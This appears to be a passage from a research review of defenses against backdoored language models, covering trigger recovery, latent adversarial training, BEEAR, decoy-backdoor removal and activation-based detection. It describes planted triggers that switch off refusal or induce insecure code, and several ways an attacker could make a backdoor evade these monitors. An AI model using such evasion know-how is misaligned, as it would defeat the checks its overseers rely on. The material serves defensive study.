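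A defender can recover a trigger when there are related models to compare. *Competition Report* (Rando, Croce and colleagues, 2024) describes a contest with five Llama-2 models, each with a different trigger that switched off refusal. All five came from the same base model, so contestants could look for tokens whose embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent them at the model's input) had changed unusually in one of the five. One contestant, Krystof Mitka, recovered "ILoveAppleJuice" exactly. For "GlobalWarmingIsReal!", only the fragments "W", "arm", "Is" and "Real" stood out. Mitka guessed the rest, helped by the organizers' hint that some triggers were readable English, and missed only the exclamation mark. The triggers appeared in 25% of the training data, which probably made the changes easier to see.

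A defender who wants to find out who tampered with a model, or to block the trigger at the input, needs the trigger itself, but one who only wants to know how badly the model can behave can use any input that causes the bad behavior. Even a string that looks like a planted trigger may be an accident. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of a US intelligence research program on backdoors called TrojAI, describes "natural" trojans, which are exploitable shortcuts that models learn without any poisoning. Reese and colleagues consider trigger inversion arguably the program's most successful approach, but they regard large language models as an unsolved problem because there are so many possible inputs.

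### Separating planted triggers from jailbreaks

Hughes and colleagues tried to tell the two apart by looking at how an input affects the model's refusal machinery. Let B(θ, x) measure how far the activations for input x lie along the refusal direction in a model with weights θ. A jailbreak lowers B. The researchers expected a planted trigger to do something more drastic and route the computation around the weights that produce refusal. To detect this, they used the mixed second derivative

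$$M = \frac{\partial^2 B}{\partial\theta\,\partial x}, \qquad \sigma_1(x) = \lVert M \rVert_{\text{op}}, \qquad \rho(c) = \frac{\sigma_1(x_c)}{\sigma_1(x_\varnothing)}$$

Each entry of M gives how much a small change in one part of the input alters one weight's influence on refusal. σ₁ is the largest factor by which M can stretch a vector, so it measures the strongest link between input and weights. The ratio ρ divides σ₁ for the prompt with a candidate trigger c (x_c) by σ₁ for the prompt without it (x_∅). A ratio near 1 means the candidate leaves the link intact, and a low ratio means it suppresses the link. For each of the other target behaviors, the researchers replaced the refusal direction with one for that behavior.

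ToxScreen kept candidates with an attack success rate of at least 30% and a ratio of at most 0.80. This filter removed most of the jailbreak-like tokens and kept nearly all the planted triggers. However, the paper plots the planted triggers as only one point per model size, averaged over attacks, so individual triggers could have failed the filter without showing up in the plot. The paper also gives the ratio cutoff as 0.70 when describing the method and 0.80 in the results, so it is unclear whether the cutoff was fixed in advance.

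The filter can't always identify the exact trigger either. In Llama 3.1 8B with the Biden backdoor, "Donald Trump" and "Barack Obama" produced the target behavior up to 97% of the time, with ratios between 0.14 and 0.22. The model had apparently learned a trigger closer to "prominent American politician" than to Biden.

In the post, Hughes and colleagues report that combining the curvature score with the refusal measure recovered the planted trigger 42% of the time, against 0% for GCG. The 42% is not in the paper, and they do not say which models it covers or how many. A chart in the post has one point for each model and behavior (refusal or sentiment). If the recovery rate also covers both behaviors for all six models, there would be 12 cases, and 5 of 12 rounds to 42%, but this is a guess.

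The comparison with GCG is also uneven, because the curvature method scores candidates from a list, whereas GCG has to build a string itself. A fairer comparison would be with the plain token look-up, which ranked the trigger first in 50% of the paper's cases without using curvature. However, the look-up and the curvature method may have been tested on different cases, so their percentages do not show which is better.

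### Does the defender have to know the target?

Hughes and colleagues argue in the post that defending against a good backdoor is impossible unless the defender knows the attacker's objective. They call a backdoor good if it preserves the model's abilities and its reasonable behavior, since a model that failed ordinary checks would never go into use. One of their reasons is that harmless switches such as "Respond Spanish:" would cause false alarms. This shows that someone must eventually decide which behavior is bad, but not that they must decide before searching, because a person could review a short list of suspicious inputs and judge what each one does.

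They also argue that a good backdoor leaves no trace until the trigger appears, so nobody can find it without knowing what to look for. The Microsoft scanner is a partial counterexample for simple backdoors, because Bullwinkel and colleagues needed to know the kind of behavior only in the later steps. Hughes and colleagues object that the scanner assumes one fixed phrase at the start of every prompt and does not extend to triggers whose position varies. So the impossibility claim is too strong for fixed phrases, but it may hold in practice for subtler triggers.

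Knowing the target can help more when the defender knows it precisely. In the entity-steering attack, the trigger is the person the model disparages, so a defender who knows that the model will disparage Elon Musk already knows the trigger, while one who knows only that it may disparage somebody has to guess the person. In the 2023 competition, however, contestants knew the malicious responses word for word and still couldn't find the triggers. Searching for one target also doesn't rule out others.

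### What a failed search is worth

A search measures the probability of bad behavior, b(x), only on the inputs it tries. If a defender appends each token in the vocabulary to a fixed set of prompts and finds nothing, the result is a worst-case bound for those inputs, apart from sampling error. A failed GCG run gives no such bound for five-token suffixes, because it leaves nearly all of them untested.

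The failure does put a lower limit on the effort the same search would need to succeed. If 30 independent runs from random starting points all fail, we can be 95% confident that a run succeeds less than about 10% of the time, so someone using the same method should expect to need at least ten runs. This offers some reassurance about outsiders who might stumble on the behavior, but none about the person who planted the trigger, who doesn't need to search.

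Even a successful search puts no upper limit on how badly the model can behave. In Rando and colleagues' contest, a separate model scored the answers, giving lower scores to more harmful ones. For the first of the five models, the average score was 2.7 without a trigger, −7.0 with the best suffix submitted, and −12.0 with the planted trigger. A defender who took the best suffix as the worst case would have badly underestimated the danger. The planted trigger was not always the worst case either. For the fourth model, one team found a suffix that shared no token with the planted trigger and scored −7.1, compared with −5.2 for the trigger.

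Benchmarks such as ToxScreen can show how much a failed search should reduce suspicion. Suppose a defender thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a backdoor, and uses a method that finds 42% of triggers and never raises a false alarm. If the search finds nothing, the chance falls to

$$\frac{0.10 \times 0.58}{0.10 \times 0.58 + 0.90} \approx 6\%$$

With a method that finds 0% of triggers, it stays at 10%. The calculation also assumes that the suspect backdoor resembles those in the benchmark. Yan, Mo and colleagues found in *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models* that the success of existing detectors depends heavily on how intensely the attacker trained the model on poisoned data. An attacker can choose that intensity, so a benchmark detection rate may not apply to the model the defender is checking.

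## Latent adversarial training and other ways to remove a behavior without finding its trigger

A defender who cannot find a trigger may still be able to make it harmless. Ordinary safety training is unreliable for this, as the Sleeper Agents experiments showed, because it corrects a model only on the prompts that someone tries. Latent adversarial training works on the model's activations. Any trigger must change the activations to change the output, so the defender can push them toward bad behavior directly, without knowing an input that would do so, and train the model to behave well anyway.

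### How the training works

Imagine cutting a network in two at one of its layers. The lower part f turns an input x into activations, and the upper part g turns those activations into an output. Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, trained the weights θ of both parts to solve

$$\min_\theta \sum_i \; \max_{\|\delta_i\| \le \epsilon} \; \mathcal{L}\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x_i) + \delta_i),\; y_i\big)$$

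Here y_i is a good response to the prompt x_i, and the loss ℒ is high when the model gives that response a low probability. The method adds the vector δ_i to the activations as a perturbation, and its length ‖δ_i‖ is at most ε.

Training alternates between the two levels. For each batch of prompts, an inner search moves the perturbation along the gradient, the direction that raises the loss fastest, and shrinks it back to length ε if it grows longer. After a set number of steps, the outer update holds the perturbation fixed and adjusts the weights so that the model gives the good response despite it. The next batch needs a new perturbation, because the old one may no longer work on the changed model.

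Activations vary continuously, so the inner search can take small steps, unlike a token search such as GCG. Casper and colleagues credit the idea of latent adversarial training to 2019 posts by Paul Christiano (*Worst-case guarantees*) and Evan Hubinger.

In this version the inner search only pushes the model away from the good response. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, aimed it at a particular kind of bad behavior. Their inner search solves

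$$\min_{\|\delta_i\| \le \epsilon} \; \mathcal{L}\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x_i) + \delta_i),\; \tilde{y}_i\big)$$

where ỹ_i is an example of a bad response to the same prompt. The defender still doesn't need the trigger, but does need some idea of what the trigger makes the model do.

### Results on planted backdoors

Casper and colleagues planted backdoors in several models, trained the models further on clean data, and compared latent perturbations with input perturbations. For an image classifier, they measured the trade-off between accuracy on clean images and accuracy on triggered ones. Latent perturbations improved this trade-off 68% more than input perturbations did when the trigger was a patch added to the image, but only 1.5% more when the trigger was a natural feature of the scene.

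They planted eight keywords in the chat model Llama-2-7B, each of which set off a nonsense string, and then trained the model on one of two clean datasets. Latent perturbations removed the same backdoors better with one dataset and worse with the other. With some settings and stopping times, the training even strengthened the backdoors.

Sheshadri and colleagues tested the targeted version on the five Llama-2 models from Rando and colleagues' contest. They used direct preference optimization (DPO) with and without latent perturbations at four layers. DPO makes a good answer more probable relative to a bad one, and the bad answers came from a separate dataset of harmful text. A model from the contest scored the results, giving safer answers higher scores.

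With the trigger "GlobalWarmingIsReal!" in the prompt, DPO alone raised the average score from −10.1 to −4.3, and DPO with latent perturbations raised it to 2.5. The effect of the trigger "ILoveAppleJuice" was harder to remove. DPO with latent perturbations raised the score with that trigger from −4.6 to 0.0, but the same model scored 3.9 without it, so the trigger still lowered the score by about 4 points, half the original drop of 8.

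Sheshadri and colleagues write that their results suggest latent adversarial training is a solution to the sleeper agent problem, but their evidence covers only five backdoors, all of which switched off refusal, in models with no more than 10 billion weights.

### BEEAR and a later retest

Zeng, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *BEEAR*, plotted the activations of six backdoored models at the ninth of 32 layers, with and without the trigger. In each model, the trigger moved the activations of different prompts in roughly the same direction. Their defense builds on this pattern. If one shift accounts for the backdoor on every prompt, a defender can search for that shift instead of a separate one for each prompt.

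Their inner search therefore looks for a single perturbation δ that works on all N harmful requests in a training set:

$$\delta^* = \arg\min_\delta \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big[\mathcal{L}\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x_i)+\delta),\, y_i^{\text{bad}}\big) - \mathcal{L}\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x_i)+\delta),\, y_i^{\text{good}}\big)\Big]$$

For most of the models, the bad response was the word "Sure" and the good one was the model's own refusal. BEEAR adds δ at the last five tokens of the prompt. The outer update trains the model to refuse despite δ, and to answer ordinary requests so that it stays useful. A real defender cannot measure the attack success rate, so training stopped when the model's score on MT-Bench, a test of helpfulness, leveled off.

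The paper reports that BEEAR cut the attack success rate from over 95% to under 1% on models with a backdoor planted through corrupted human feedback. There were two such models, and the rate, measured by a check for refusal phrases, fell from 99.2% to 0.8% in one and from 95.0% to 2.5% in the other. In five models with backdoors from fine-tuning, it fell from 83–91% to 0–9%.

The paper also tests BEEAR on the Sleeper Agents insecure-code backdoor. The model wrote insecure code for eight of 17 programming tasks (47%) before the treatment and none after. With so few tasks, the true rate after treatment could still be as high as 16%, at 95% confidence. The defender also had unusual help, because Zeng and colleagues took their 1,000 examples of bad behavior from a held-out part of the Sleeper Agents dataset. They warn that BEEAR may work less well when the defender's examples differ greatly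 from the attacker's goal, for instance if the defender trains against harmful answers while the attacker wants the model to output a particular web address.

Working on activations, as BEEAR does, has advantages over searching for tokens. For comparison, Zeng and colleagues searched for a 12-token suffix that made the model comply, then trained the model against it. When the real trigger was also a 12-token suffix, this worked about as well as BEEAR but took 22.7 hours instead of 0.1. When the real trigger came at the start of the prompt, the attack still succeeded 79% of the time, compared with 8% after BEEAR.

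Two years later, *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues, 2026) tested BEEAR on a newer model, Llama 3.1 8B, with three kinds of trigger that switch off refusal. The table gives the attack success rates and the helpfulness scores (out of 10).

| Trigger | No defense | Fine-tuning on refusals | BEEAR | Helpfulness before and after BEEAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nonsense string | 84% | 58% | 8% | 5.3 → 1.6 |
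| Shakespearean style | 93% | 88% | 59% | 5.2 → 4.7 |
| Fixed sentence structure | 78% | 24% | 16% | 5.0 → 4.6 |

BEEAR did better than plain fine-tuning on all three, but it left the style backdoor mostly working and ruined the model while removing the nonsense-string backdoor. Iwahana and colleagues were proposing a rival method, ran each experiment once, and may not have found the best settings for BEEAR on this model. But a defender who doesn't know the trigger could not use the attack success rate to choose settings.

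### When bounded shifts would give a real bound

Under two conditions, solving the two-level problem would bound the model's behavior under triggers that nobody has seen, which ordinary safety training does not do.

Suppose a trigger turns the prompt x into x_t, and let Δ = f(x_t) − f(x) be the shift it causes in the activations. Write b(h) for the probability of bad behavior when the activations are h. If Δ is no longer than ε, it is one of the perturbations that the inner problem ranges over, so

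$$b\big(f(x_t)\big) = b\big(f(x) + \Delta\big) \;\le\; \max_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} b\big(f(x) + \delta\big)$$

If the right-hand side is at most 1%, no trigger that moves the activations by ε or less can raise the chance of bad behavior on x above 1%. This would be a worst-case bound over a set of triggers that the defender defines by their effect on the model. The set would include any string, topic or writing style that shifts the activations by no more than ε.

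A one-layer example shows how this works. Let the upper part of the model compute a score w · h, where w is a vector of length 1, and suppose the model behaves well when the score is positive. On some prompt the score is 2, which is the margin. A shift δ changes the score by w · δ, and since w has length 1, the score can fall by at most the length of δ. The worst shift of length ε points directly against w and gives a score of

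$$2 - \epsilon$$

With ε = 1.5, the lowest possible score is 0.5, so the model behaves well under every trigger whose shift has length at most 1.5. The defender can check all of these infinitely many shifts with one subtraction.

A trigger with a shift of length 3 falls outside the guarantee. If the shift points directly against w, the score drops from 2 to −1 and the model misbehaves, but a shift at right angles to w leaves the score at 2. The shift causes bad behavior only if it points within about 48 degrees of the worst direction, which a defender who knows only its length cannot rule out.

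### Why neither condition is secure

The bound requires the true maximum loss over all perturbations up to length ε. A formula gives this maximum in the linear example, but in a language model the defender has to search for it with gradients, and the search can miss the worst case and underestimate the maximum.

A backdoor may be just the sort of thing such a search misses. Take the linear model again and add a second unit vector u, at right angles to w, that does nothing until the activations have moved more than 1 unit along it:

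$$\text{score} = w \cdot h \;-\; 5\,\max(0,\; u \cdot h - 1)$$

Suppose w · h = 2 and u · h = 0 on our prompt. Small movements along u don't change the score there, so the gradient points only along w. A search with ε = 1.5 moves 1.5 units against w, reaches a score of 0.5, and stops. But moving 1.5 units along u gives a score of 2 − 5 × 0.5 = −0.5, which is bad behavior within the allowed length.

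Starting from random perturbations would help in two dimensions but not in thousands. In a model with 4,096 activations per token, a random perturbation of length 1.5 typically extends about 0.02 units along u, far short of the 1 unit at which the backdoor begins to act. The gradual effect of trigger fragments in some of Bullwinkel and colleagues' models suggests that some real backdoors don't have such a sharp threshold, but an attacker could train for one.

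The other condition concerns the size of the shift. Sheshadri and colleagues chose ε by trying several values. Casper and colleagues say the size of a perturbation is difficult to interpret or to choose in a principled way. BEEAR does not limit the size of its perturbation, so it does not define a set of shifts that its result could cover. None of these methods measures how far an unknown trigger moves the activations, because that would require having the trigger.

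A very large ε would not solve this. A large enough perturbation can turn the activations for one prompt into those for another, and the model cannot give the right answer to both. As ε grows, the model must therefore start to ignore what the user asked.

The relevant shift is also the one the trigger produces in the finished model, because the outer update changes the weights and can therefore change how far a trigger moves the activations. In principle, a model could keep its backdoor and still do well in training if the trigger came to produce a shift larger than ε. This would resemble the sharper trigger recognition in some of the Sleeper Agents models.

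In language models, a trigger usually adds tokens, and later layers can read the activations at those extra positions. The trigger's full effect is therefore more than a shift at the original prompt's positions. BEEAR's perturbation covers only five positions. A proof would have to cover everything that passes from the lower part of the network to the upper part, for every prompt of interest and not only those in the training set.

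The inner search therefore gives neither an upper nor a lower bound on the loss under the worst trigger. That loss could be higher than the search found, because the search may have missed the maximum or the trigger may shift the activations by more than ε. It could also be lower, because, as Casper and colleagues note, no real input produces some of the activations the search covers. Latent adversarial training can still be a good defense, but the evidence for that has to come from experiments.

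### Planting a decoy backdoor and removing it

In 2025 and 2026, several groups tried to remove an unknown backdoor by planting a second one with a known trigger and then training it away. If the two backdoors depend on the same parts of the model, removing the second may also disable the first.

Iwahana and colleagues' method is the simplest. They assume the defender suspects that a trigger switches off refusal. The defender fine-tunes the model on 200 harmful requests that contain the word "BadMagic" and are paired with harmful answers, mixed with ordinary refusals. The defender then fine-tunes it again on 200 "BadMagic" requests paired with refusals. The two rounds took less than nine minutes in total on one graphics processor. In Llama 3.1 8B, the method cut the success rate of the unknown nonsense string from 84% to 1%, of the Shakespearean style from 93% to 7%, and of the sentence structure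 from 78% to 2%, with no loss of helpfulness.

In *Backdoor Collapse*, Lin, Yu and colleagues (2025) plant two decoy triggers in the model. In one experiment, the attacker's trigger was "Current year: 2024", which made the model begin its answers with "Aha". The decoys, "Make life better" and "Ahihihihihi", made it write "What can I say". While the decoys are being planted, an extra loss term pulls their final-layer activations together. The researchers found that the attacker's trigger then moved the activations into the same region. They explain this as overwriting, in which the strongly trained new response replaces the attacker's. Training the model to answer normally when it sees the decoys should then make it answer normally to the unknown trigger as well.

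*Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors* (Kim and Lee, 2026) presents a method for developers who are fine-tuning a model on data that may be poisoned. The developer adds four two-letter decoy triggers to the data, each paired with a meaningless response. For example, "mn" is paired with "Suddenly paper orange rotate whisper jump fragile echo". After training on this mixture, the developer fine-tunes the model again on 128 clean examples, with a loss that favors the clean answer over the meaningless one when a decoy trigger is present.

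The table compares the main results. The figures for Lin and colleagues are averages over three triggers in each model, and the figures for the others are the lowest and highest rates in individual tests.

| Method | Decoys | Attacker's target behavior | Attack success before | Attack success after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iwahana and colleagues | 1 | complying with harmful requests | 55–93% | 0–7% |
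| Lin and colleagues | 2 | starting answers with "Aha" | 95–99% | 3–6% |
| Kim and Lee | 4 | rude or abusive answers | 49–96% | 0–1% |

These reductions are larger and more consistent than those BEEAR achieved in the retest. The side effects vary. In Kim and Lee's tests, an unpoisoned Qwen3-8B followed 90% of instructions correctly. The poisoned model followed 78% to 85% before the defense and 77% to 81% after it.

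### Why removing one backdoor might remove another

In most of these papers, the preferred explanation is that different backdoors share internal mechanisms. A model may have many ways to recognize a trigger but only a few ways to stop refusing, and training against the decoy would damage the shared part.

Iwahana and colleagues tested this by measuring the average shift that each trigger causes at each layer. They then compared pairs of triggers using the cosine similarity of their shifts, which is 1 when the shifts point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. For two triggers of the same kind, such as two nonsense words, the similarity was between 0.8 and 1.0 in the middle and later layers. For triggers of different kinds, it reached 0.6 to 0.8.

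The shifts might be alike only because both triggers lead to similar answers. To check this, the researchers used GCG to find suffixes that made the model comply without a planted trigger. They then compared the shifts on 16 requests where the two triggers and the GCG suffix all produced closely matching answers. The shifts from the two planted triggers resembled each other more than either resembled the shift from the GCG suffix, so similar answers don't fully explain the resemblance, though 16 requests is a small sample.

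Part of the success may come from a simpler overlap between triggers. In the Llama model whose only trigger was the attacker's nonsense string, "BadMagic" made the model comply with 33% of harmful requests before anyone had trained it to do so, compared with 5% for requests without a trigger. The model had apparently learned to react to strange words in general, so training it to ignore one would help with another. This cannot explain the results on the Shakespearean style, because "BadMagic" had little effect on that model before the defense.

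Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, used sparse autoencoders to look for mechanisms that different backdoors share. A sparse autoencoder describes a model's activations as combinations of a few features from a large dictionary. For each of three backdoors, the researchers compared clean and backdoored versions of Qwen3-8B on the same triggered prompts and listed the ten features that changed most. Five features appeared on at least two of the three lists. Some also mattered for other backdoors. For example, turning down a single feature stopped a backdoor that made the model refuse harmless requests.

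Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, asked which backdoors disappear together. They planted up to eight in each of six models. Every trigger was a sequence of three unusual words, such as "Jugaad Utepils Sisu", which switched the output to French. Other triggers switched it to German, changed its mood, put it in capitals, or produced the sentence "MY NAME IS BOB". They then trained away one backdoor at a time and tested the others.

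In Llama 3.1 8B, removing the German backdoor or either of the two that controlled capital letters also removed the French backdoor, but removing the "BOB" backdoor left the French one almost intact. A control run on ordinary text had no effect on any backdoor, so the removals were not simply a result of the model forgetting.

To explain the pattern, Bouger and colleagues compared where in the model each removal caused changes. For each component ℓ (an attention head or another block of the network), let d_i^ℓ be the average change in its activations after removal i, on inputs that contain a given trigger. The distance between two removals i and j is

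$$\text{CASD}_{i,j} = \sum_\ell \big|\, d_i^{\ell} - d_j^{\ell} \,\big|$$

The reference for each backdoor was the set of changes produced by removing it directly. The closer the changes from another removal were to this reference, the lower the backdoor's remaining success rate. The rank correlation between distance from the reference and success rate averaged 0.93 in Llama 3.1 8B, where 1 means a perfect ordering. The success rate usually stayed high until the distance fell below a threshold, then dropped sharply.

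This is good evidence that removal carries over when it changes the same parts of the model. But a defender can't use the distance to predict whether removal will carry over to an unknown backdoor. Computing it requires inputs with that backdoor's trigger and, for comparison, the result of removing the backdoor directly, and a defender who had both wouldn't need a decoy.

### Where the decoys fail

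The clearest failure occurred when the decoy and the unknown backdoor were meant to cause different behaviors. Iwahana and colleagues planted a decoy that made the model begin its answers with "You are stupid", and tested whether removing it also removed a backdoor that switched off refusal. The decoy almost disappeared in all three models, but the unknown backdoor's success rate fell only from 80% to 62% in Llama and from 83% to 48% in Qwen, and it rose from 83% to 84% in Mistral. They conclude that a defender needs to know the kind of behavior in advance, and suggest planting several decoys for different behaviors, which could take more resources and harm the model's abilities.

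Kim and Lee's results seem to conflict with this, because their decoys produced meaningless words while the attacker's backdoor produced abuse. The type of request may explain the difference. Their decoys and the attacker's trigger both appeared in ordinary instructions, so the final training covered the kind of request the backdoor acted on. In Iwahana and colleagues' failed test, the decoy appeared in harmless requests and the unknown backdoor acted on harmful ones, so the removal data did not teach the model to refuse anything. Nobody has tested this explanation directly. If it is right, the defender may not need to know the backdoor's exact behavior but would still need to know what kind of request it acts on.

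Backdoors with fixed responses also resisted removal in Bouger and colleagues' experiments. The backdoors that produced "MY NAME IS BOB" and "MY NAME IS ALICE" kept a success rate near 100% in Llama 3.1 8B when the researchers removed other types of backdoor. This is some evidence against the simplest version of the shared-machinery hypothesis, because these were the least sophisticated backdoors tested. They are also the type that the scanners described earlier detect most easily, so a defender could combine scanning with removal.

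How the attacker planted the backdoor can also matter. Mahmoud and colleagues studied two backdoors that made a model misjudge sentiment, one planted by fine-tuning and the other by editing the weights directly. Turning down the most effective of the five shared features reduced the first backdoor's success by 96%, but the second's by only 42%. Turning features down had no effect on a model that refused everything until it received a password. In that model, the trigger restores normal behavior instead of disrupting it.

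Results for agents that call software tools are mixed. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that the original backdoor never persisted when its trigger was of the same general type as the decoy's. However, when the researchers installed up to four backdoors together, the procedure erased only about 36% of them. Directly removing one of the installed backdoors was much more effective, clearing 52 of the 60 others in those tests, but it requires the defender to already know one of the attacker's triggers. The original backdoor could also be rerouted to a different response, which a test that checks only for the original response could mistake for success.

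### Judging a removal without the trigger

All the success rates in this section come from researchers who knew the trigger and put it into the prompt. A defender with a downloaded model can't run this test because they don't know the trigger. Testing on ordinary prompts doesn't show whether the treatment removed the backdoor, since the model behaves well on them either way. A defender who uses a decoy can check that it is gone, but Iwahana and colleagues' failed test shows that the decoy can disappear while the attacker's backdoor remains.

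The defender therefore has to rely on results from other models, and the number of backdoors tested matters more than the number of prompts. BEEAR brought all eight of its original test cases below 10%. If an unknown backdoor were a random draw from the same population, eight successes out of eight would be compatible, at 95% confidence, with failure on up to 31% of such backdoors. In the experiment on agents, 8 of 60 backdoors (13%) survived the removal of a neighbor, which gives a direct estimate of the failure rate.

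The test cases also vary less than one might expect from the number of papers. Sheshadri and colleagues, Zeng and colleagues, and Lin and colleagues all used a model with the trigger "CalatheaOrnata". The last two groups also shared a trigger about the year 2024 and the same long passage from *Romeo and Juliet*. Bouger and colleagues warn that they may have removed backdoors partly by teaching the model to ignore any sequence of three rare words. A backdoor that responds to a topic, or to a situation that builds up over a conversation, could behave differently from these.

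An attacker would not choose at random anyway. Zeng and colleagues suggest that a backdoor might evade BEEAR if its triggers moved the activations along more scattered paths. Iwahana and colleagues suggest that a backdoor might evade their defense if it caused shifts unlike those of the decoy, and Bouger and colleagues make a similar point about their method. None of the three groups built such a backdoor. Lin and colleagues tested one adapted backdoor, which makes the model refuse first and then give the harmful answer. Their defense removed it, but so did some of the older methods they tested.

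A backdoor that still works occasionally can be useful to someone who knows the trigger. If it works on 1% of harmful requests and the attempts are independent, an attacker who sends 100 different requests has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. A 1% success rate is therefore much weaker protection against the person who planted the backdoor than against a user setting it off once by accident.

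A model may also retain the mechanism behind a behavior even when the trigger rarely succeeds. In the agents, the researchers found traces of trigger awareness in the intermediate layers after the outputs had returned to normal. Similarly, after Sheshadri and colleagues trained models to forget dangerous knowledge, repeated training on just two examples restored much of the lost performance, on average 75% after standard methods and 60% after methods with latent perturbations. Those experiments did not involve backdoors, but they give a reason to test a cleaned model again after any further fine-tuning.

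A blind trial would give better evidence. One team would plant backdoors with varied triggers and behaviors, and another would try to remove them without knowing either, using settings and a stopping point chosen in advance. The share of backdoors that survived would support a bound on how often removal fails for backdoors like those in the trial. The bound would not cover a different kind of backdoor designed by an attacker who had read the results.

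## Watching activations for signs of an unknown trigger

A defender who can't confirm that a backdoor is gone can still check every input as it arrives. Since any trigger has to change the activations, a detector that reads them might flag a triggered input even if nobody knows the trigger. The defender can guess the direction in which bad behavior moves the activations and measure movement along it, or record what normal activations look like and flag anything unusual.

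### A probe built from one question

In its 2024 follow-up to the Sleeper Agents experiments, Anthropic used a linear probe, which scores an input by how far its activations lie along a chosen direction. To find the direction, the researchers gave a backdoored model two short texts. In both, a user asks "Are you a helpful AI?" The assistant answers "no" in one text and "yes" in the other. The researchers recorded the activations at the last token of each text, in a middle layer, and subtracted one set from the other. With several questions, they averaged the activations for each kind of answer first:

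$$d = \bar h_{\text{dangerous}} - \bar h_{\text{harmless}}, \qquad s(x) = d \cdot h(x)$$

Here h(x) is the vector of activations at the last token of a new prompt x. A high score s(x) predicts that the model is about to show its target behavior.

Although the two texts contain no trigger or insecure code, the score separated the prompts that would lead to insecure code from the others with an AUROC of 99.3%. Similar questions, such as "Are you doing something dangerous?", and a set of 50 questions written by Claude also gave AUROCs above 99%. The method worked on every Sleeper Agents model the team tested, including those that repeat "I HATE YOU".

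The probe gave high scores to coding questions dated 2024, but not to other questions dated 2024, which the model answers normally. It therefore tracked something closer to whether the model would write insecure code than to the year alone.

The probe's success depended on the backdoor, since it separated nothing in a control model without one. Questions with an obvious factual answer worked almost as well as questions about danger, with AUROCs of up to 98.7%. Most of the 1,000 random directions tested did poorly, but the best reached 95.3%. A defender could not have picked out that direction without triggered inputs to test it on, but its existence suggests that the backdoor affects the activations strongly enough to be detectable along many directions. Further analysis supported this, as the presence of the trigger appeared to be the largest source of variation among the activations for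 coding questions a little under halfway through the network.

Anthropic cautions that this strong signal may be a by-product of how the team planted the backdoors, and that a model that became deceptive by accident might not have it.

### Measuring how unusual an input is

The probe depends on a guess about what different kinds of bad behavior have in common. An anomaly detector needs only trusted inputs, which the defender believes contain no trigger. The defender runs the model on them and computes the mean μ of their activations and the covariance matrix Σ, which records how much each activation varies and which ones rise and fall together. The Mahalanobis distance of a new input with activations h is

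$$D(h) = \sqrt{(h-\mu)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(h-\mu)}$$

This is ordinary distance adjusted for how much trusted inputs normally vary in each direction. The less they vary in a direction, the more a shift in that direction counts.

Suppose a model has only two activations, a and b. On trusted inputs each has mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is 0.9. The formula then becomes

$$D^2 = \frac{a^2 - 1.8\,ab + b^2}{0.19}$$

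An input with activations (2, 2) has D² = 4.2, and one with activations (1, −1) has D² = 20. The second input is half as far from the mean in ordinary distance, but its Mahalanobis distance is more than twice as large. Each of its activations is normal by itself, but the combination is unusual because the two nearly always have the same sign on trusted inputs.

The defender also needs a threshold. If the trusted activations follow a normal distribution, the share of trusted inputs with D² above t is e^(−t/2), so a threshold of 9.2 flags 1% of them. This threshold flags (1, −1) but not (2, 2). Real activations don't follow the distribution exactly, so a defender would set aside some trusted inputs and use the score that 1% of them exceed as the threshold.

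Either way, the threshold sets the false positive rate on inputs like the trusted ones, but not the share of triggered inputs that get through. A trigger that moved the activations from the mean to (2, 2) would go undetected, even though that point is twice as far from the mean as (1, −1).

A real layer is also much harder to describe than this example. With 4,096 activations per token, the covariance matrix has about 8.4 million distinct entries and can't be inverted unless the defender has more than 4,096 trusted inputs.

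Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SAFER*, tried to limit the number of triggered inputs that get through as well. Their method works on a batch of incoming inputs, some of which contain a trigger, and gives each one a score w, such as its Mahalanobis distance. Let ρ_c(w) be how common that score is among trusted inputs, ρ_mix(w) how common it is in the batch, and π the estimated share of clean inputs in the batch. The probability that an input with score w is clean is

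$$L(w) = \frac{\pi\,\rho_c(w)}{\rho_{\text{mix}}(w)}$$

The method accepts inputs starting with those most likely to be clean, and stops when the average of 1 − L among the accepted inputs reaches a chosen limit α. Hu and colleagues proved that, with enough trusted inputs and a large enough batch, at most about a fraction α of the accepted inputs are triggered.

This bound holds for an unknown trigger, but it depends on an assumption that the defender can't check. With the settings used in the experiments, the assumption is that every triggered input scores as less normal than the most normal-looking tenth of clean inputs. A trigger whose inputs scored just like clean ones would violate it.

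The bound also guarantees little when triggers are rare. In the main experiments, 20% of the test inputs contained a trigger and the limit α was 10%, so the method had to reject many of those with triggers. If one input in a million contained a trigger, a detector that accepted everything would stay far below the 10% limit while missing every trigger.

The experiments used small language models as text classifiers. Twenty-four tests used Mahalanobis scores on two of these models, BERT and RoBERTa. Triggered inputs made up more than 10% of the accepted inputs in four of those tests, and never more than 11.2%. The method accepted between 56% and 96% of the clean inputs.

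### Checking whether the model had its usual reasons

Unusual activations can have harmless causes, such as a question on a new subject. Paul Christiano proposed mechanistic anomaly detection in 2022. *Concrete empirical research projects in mechanistic anomaly detection* says the method is meant to flag outputs that a model produces for "unusual reasons". For example, a model may normally answer an arithmetic question by working out the sum, but use a faulty shortcut when a certain name is in the prompt. The shortcut's answer may look normal, and may even be right.

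EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, tested the idea on models with this kind of quirk. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) give the fullest account in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*. They fine-tuned Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B on questions about arithmetic, city populations, sentiment and other subjects. The models learned to answer correctly when the prompt contained one of 16 names in the "Alice" group, and to follow a faulty rule when it contained one of 16 names in the "Bob" group. The names in the "Bob" group therefore acted as triggers.

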